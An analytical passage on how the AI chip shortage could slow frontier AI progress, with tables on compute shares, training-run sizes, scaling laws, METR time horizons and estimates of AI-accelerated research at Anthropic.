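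Spending by AI developers supports this. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In May, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to process them.

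Developers can expand their computing faster than the world's chip supply grows for a while by increasing their share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.19 million. Their combined total was about 15 percent of all the capacity sold. The table shows how much of the central scenario's capacity the two companies would need if their combined computing tripled or quadrupled every year.

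| End of year | World total, millions of H100-equivalents | Share if the two triple every year | Share if they quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 15% | 15% |
| 2026 | 53 | 17% | 22% |
| 2027 | 130 | 21% | 37% |
| 2028 | 260 | 30% | 72% |
| 2029 | 490 | 49% | more than 100% |
| 2030 | 870 | 82% | – |

OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The two companies together could keep up that pace through 2027, but in 2028 they would need nearly three-quarters of the world's AI chips, including many that Google and Meta own and use themselves. In the low supply scenario, they would need all of the world's AI chips. They could triple their capacity each year until 2029 or 2030. So the chip shortage may not slow the leading developers' growth much until a year or two after it slows the industry as a whole. It would slow smaller companies sooner, because the leaders would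 outbid them.

### How large a training run the supply allows

Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that a developer would use 80 percent of its chips for training, which now looks much too high. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve customers and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of the computing for research and development went to experiments rather than final training runs.

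Suppose instead that in 2030 the leading developer has 20 percent of the world's AI chips, uses half of them for research and development, and puts a third of that half into its largest run. The run would then get about 3 percent of the world's chips. Applied to the chips sold by the end of 2029, and with as many operations per chip as in Epoch AI's study, this gives:

| Scenario | Chips in the run, millions of H100-equivalents | Operations |
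|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0.9×10²⁹ |
| Central | 16 | 1.5×10²⁹ |
| High | 22 | 2.0×10²⁹ |

The central result is 300 times the training compute of Grok 4. To reach it by mid-2030, training compute would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year, well below the trend of fivefold a year. The result is also close to Epoch AI's forecast of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, because the much larger chip supply offsets the smaller share going to one run.

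The one-third share of research chips used for the largest run is a guess and may be too high. With the same fractions, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supported a run of 2.6×10²⁷ operations, about five times the largest known run. Developers no longer publish these figures, so larger runs may have taken place, but the 2030 estimates could also be several times too high. A developer could triple the size of its largest run by pausing other research and using all of its research chips, but only once. After that, its largest runs would grow about as fast as its total supply of chips.

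## What slower growth in computing would do to AI progress

If computing power grows more slowly, AI developers will train models of any given size later. Slower growth means a longer delay, but the effect on AI progress also depends on what else improves in the meantime.

### How long a hundredfold increase takes

A language model learns by predicting text, and its prediction error falls in a regular way as developers use more training compute:

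**error = floor + a × C^(−b)**

Scaling laws predict a language model's error as a floor plus aC^(−b), where C is training compute and a and b are constants that researchers estimate by training many smaller models. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict every word. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study implies that b is about 0.15 if training data grows along with the model. A hundredfold increase in compute would then roughly halve the error above the floor, since 100^(−0.15) is about 0.5.

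| Growth in training compute per year | Years to a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|
| 5-fold (trend since 2020) | 2.9 |
| 4-fold | 3.3 |
| 3.1-fold (central supply scenario, to 2030) | 4.1 |
| 2-fold | 6.6 |
| 1.36-fold (better chips, no extra wafers) | 15 |

If growth in computing slows from fourfold to twofold a year, the first hundredfold increase is delayed by 3.3 years and the second by 6.6 years. Developers can still eventually train models of any size as long as computing keeps growing, but the delay gets longer with each further hundredfold increase.

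The formula predicts a model's error, which is a poor guide to its usefulness. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes 13 percent of such jobs, and one that gets 99 percent right finishes 37 percent. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore make a model useful enough to sell, while a larger one elsewhere may change nothing that customers notice. The formula also doesn't cover the further training that developers do after the text-prediction stage.

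### Which uses compete for the chips

Large training runs need many connected chips at once, often for months. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers reinforce the attempts that succeed. Generating those attempts uses much of the computing. Researchers also run thousands of smaller experiments to find out which ideas work. Serving customers uses the rest of the computing and brings in the money that funds the other uses.

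Final training runs take a small part of research computing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts the share at a tenth in one calculation, based on Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. This is consistent with the earlier assumption that the largest run gets a third of a developer's research chips, since a run of four months would then use a ninth of the year's research computing.

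In 2026 the developers' own AI agents also came to use a lot of computing. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents, according to Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. At $2.40 an hour, the top rent Patel reported for an H100, $23,000 would rent about 400 H100s for a full day. The real number is lower if OpenAI calculates these bills at the prices it charges customers.

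Rationing is clearest in the rental market. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues asked every chip-rental company they knew for a small cluster, but every cluster was already taken. They also believed Anthropic's revenue would have grown even faster in February with more computing. Small buyers probably suffer most, because universities and startups can't sign contracts large enough to interest cloud companies.

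Developers had begun to ration in other ways before 2026. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to subscribers paying $200 a month, and to other paying subscribers about a week later. Sam Altman said the release was staggered because the company had run out of GPUs. That August, Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits after some subscribers had run its coding agent around the clock. Delays and limits are weaker evidence of scarcity than rents, because companies also hold models back for safety reasons and would limit the heaviest users of a flat-rate subscription anyway.

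### A model of slower progress

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how slower growth in computing would affect AI's abilities. They used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

Their calculation has two parts:

**time horizon = F(A × C)**

**growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × E^λ**

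A is the quality of the algorithms, C is training compute, and E is the compute researchers use for experiments. The function F converts the product of A and C into a time horizon. In the second line, more experiments make algorithms improve faster, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

If C and E grow at steady rates, A eventually grows steadily too, at a rate proportional to E's growth rate. If F is also a power law, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing, so halving the growth rate of computing halves that of the time horizon. These rates are logarithmic, so a fall from fourfold to twofold growth a year halves the rate.

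To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms, so only compute varies. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in 30 data points, and 95 percent after they corrected for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. Time horizons rose slightly less than expected for the largest models.

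For future computing, they used OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, which have growth slowing from about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay from the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if extra compute helps less at larger scales | 7 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

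Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after computing growth slows. Adding human researchers to the calculation changes little. If computing growth halves but hiring continues, the time horizon's growth slows by about 45 percent instead of 50.

The most important assumption is that experiments, not researchers, limit how fast algorithms improve. This rules out the possibility that AI researchers could make up for scarce chips. METR was less pessimistic in its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expected limits on computing to slow the trend somewhat, and developers to make up part of the loss by investing more in algorithms.

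### Progress in 2026, when chips were already short

AI progress sped up during the shortage. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every 7 months in the data Whitfill and colleagues used. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

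Although chips were short in 2026, spending on computing at OpenAI and Anthropic was still growing three- to fourfold a year. So 2026 can't show what happens when the leading developers' computing grows 1.8-fold a year, as the central supply scenario implies for 2030.

The year is evidence against a strict link between computing and progress. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold in a year. In the data of Whitfill and colleagues, time horizons and computing grew at nearly the same rate, so under a strict link, computing would also have had to grow about tenfold. It grew by less than half that, so something else must have contributed.

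Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that AI progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The gains are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after an earlier METR update in 2026, argues that this boost is temporary. Suppose a developer raises reinforcement learning from 5 to 50 percent of its training compute. The compute used for reinforcement learning grows tenfold even if total compute stays the same, but after that its share can at most double. AI's share of TSMC's wafers also can't rise above 100 percent, so the growth that comes from raising it is temporary too. The post predicted that the trend would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure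 shows no slowing yet.

The trend seems solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

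It is less clear that the trend measures the work AI companies need done. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. METR's best public result is about half of 27-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. Real research tasks are messier than test tasks, so it is unsurprising that the internal horizons are shorter. Their slower growth at OpenAI is a more serious objection, although four months is a short period.

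### Can better algorithms replace chips?

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have multiplied the value of each unit of training compute by about 3.5 a year. The estimate is very rough, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 37. The table multiplies this gain from algorithms by the growth in computing to get the growth in effective compute, which combines the two.

| Case | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to a hundredfold increase |
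|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4 | 3.5 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Compute slows, algorithms don't | 2 | 3.5 | 7 | 2.4 |
| Algorithms slow in proportion | 2 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress | 2 | 12 | 24 | 1.4 |

Slower growth in computing would delay AI progress by about eight months if algorithms improve regardless of computing, and by nearly two years if their improvement depends on it completely. If AI speeds up research enough, progress would be faster than before despite the slower growth in computing.

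The best evidence about the last case comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (summarized in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

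The twofold estimate could be well off. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check METR's reasons for thinking that a lack of chips won't hold Anthropic back.

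Even if METR is right, its result shows how much computing matters. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling:

- Algorithms are only one source of progress, and training compute is the other. Algorithms must therefore be improving two to three times as fast as before.
- Researchers need computing to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of that, or four to nine times.
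- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the speed-up probably has to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, close to Cotra's estimate. By this reasoning, AI makes researchers ten times as fast but only doubles the pace of progress, and much of the difference comes from the need for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, goes further. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Anthropic also had a strong reason to buy more computing for experiments once its researchers could produce ideas faster. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

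**software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

Doubling labor alone makes software progress about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both labor and research compute makes it twice as fast. After counting the extra research compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. This calculation is based on what Anthropic would have wanted to do, so it is weaker evidence than a record of what the company bought. But if it is right, slower growth in chip supply would take away much of the benefit of using AI to do research.

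### Whether AI research could run away without more chips

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a possible feedback loop in which AI improves algorithms, and the better algorithms produce better AI researchers, which improve algorithms faster still. If the loop is strong enough, AI progress could accelerate without any new chips.

In a rough test using the version of the Whitfill calculation that includes labor, progress would slow down if the stock of chips were fixed, even if AI did all the research. The test assumes that the amount of AI labor doubles whenever algorithms become twice as good. It uses estimates for OpenAI in which labor has a weight of 0.67 and research inputs as a whole have a return of 0.95, meaning that 1 percent faster growth in inputs makes algorithms improve 0.95 percent faster. Progress would accelerate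 only if the weight times the return exceeded 1, and it is 0.64.

That result could easily change. Better algorithms also make each AI researcher more capable, and the loop would accelerate if every doubling of algorithmic quality roughly tripled the effective labor. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that recent gains in AI's abilities added much more research labor than he had expected, and that a twofold speed-up without a computing bottleneck rules out the strongest bottleneck views. He still finds it plausible that a lack of computing will limit progress later, partly because some algorithms may work, or be discoverable, only at larger scales.

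AI's weak judgment is another reason to expect slower growth in computing to slow AI progress. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When computing for experiments is scarce, picking the right ten experiments is more useful than quickly writing code for a thousand, and current models are much better at writing the code.

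OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that overall progress will probably rise more slowly than the amount of code and the number of experiments, because there are many potential bottlenecks.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect faster progress. They think an AI that could replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If it does, it would arrive before a chip shortage slows the leading developers much, and the shortage would mainly limit what the automated researchers could do afterwards. The forecast relies heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic, so the forecast and the assessment aren't independent evidence.

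### What could change after 2028

This scenario assumes that the leading developers' computing grows 3.5-fold a year until the end of 2028, while they can still increase their share of the chips. After that it grows only 1.8-fold a year, in line with the world total, which roughly halves the growth rate. If progress stays proportional to computing, the doubling time then rises from 3.6 months to about 7.2. The table starts from METR's 27 hours in November 2026.

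| Time horizon at 50% success | If the trend continues | If growth halves in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| One working year | October 2028 | October 2028 |
| Ten working years | September 2029 | Mid-2030 |
| A hundred working years | September 2030 | Mid-2032 |

These dates are extrapolations, and nobody has tested a model on a ten-year task. Still, the four-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues estimated for one-month tasks looks out of date, because on the current trend AI would pass that milestone before growth in computing slows.

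A chip shortage would delay AI progress much more if the fast trend ended first. Suppose the boost from reinforcement learning runs out at the end of 2027 and the doubling time returns to seven months. AI would then reach a ten-year horizon in 2031 if growth in computing didn't slow, and in late 2033 if it slowed in 2029. That is a delay of more than two years, compared with nine months if the fast trend continued.

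In a 2025 paper, METR expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which is about where public models are now, so progress could be faster than either calculation suggests. But the rapid progress of 2026 and METR's failure to find a bottleneck for the coming year are weak evidence about 2029, when AI companies will have few wafers left to take from phone makers.

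### Who gains from scarcity

Companies that bought early gain the most. By Patel's figures, renting an H100 can cost $1 an hour more than owning one, so a company that owns 100,000 of them could spend about $880 million a year less than one that rents the same number. OpenAI's five-year contracts give it similar protection, and Nvidia's early wafer orders give it chips to sell that its rivals can't make.

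Slower growth also makes an early lead last longer. When the world's computing grows 2.6-fold in a year, a company that adds no computing loses more than 60 percent of its share, compared with 44 percent at 1.8-fold growth. Slower growth therefore makes it harder for a late entrant to catch up, particularly if AI does more of the research. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched the speed-up it got from AI by hiring any number of people. A competitor without enough chips to run its own AI researchers would have no good substitute for them.

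Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" because it decides which customers get scarce N3 wafers. This gives TSMC bargaining power, even though it has chosen to charge less than it could.

Governments have some of the same power. Taiwan hosts most of TSMC's advanced fabs, the Netherlands can restrict exports of ASML's machines, and South Korea is home to two of the three HBM makers. The United States influences all of them through its export controls, and is home to Nvidia and the largest AI developers. Any of these countries could disrupt the supply of AI chips, but none can make them alone, which limits how much pressure each can put on the others.

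The shortage also helps the United States promote its own chip industry. Chiam and colleagues note that customers who can't get enough wafers from TSMC may turn to Intel, which would earn them goodwill from the US government. China gains less. Slower progress at the frontier would give its chipmakers more time, but Huawei's accelerators add less than 2 percent to the world's new AI capacity, and Chinese developers have far fewer chips to work with in the meantime.

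Scarcity could also help governments that want to slow AI down. Tadepalli argues that if research compute drives much of the acceleration, rules restricting that compute would work better than METR's estimate suggests. Such rules are easier to enforce while nearly all leading AI chips come from one manufacturer and most go to a few large buyers.
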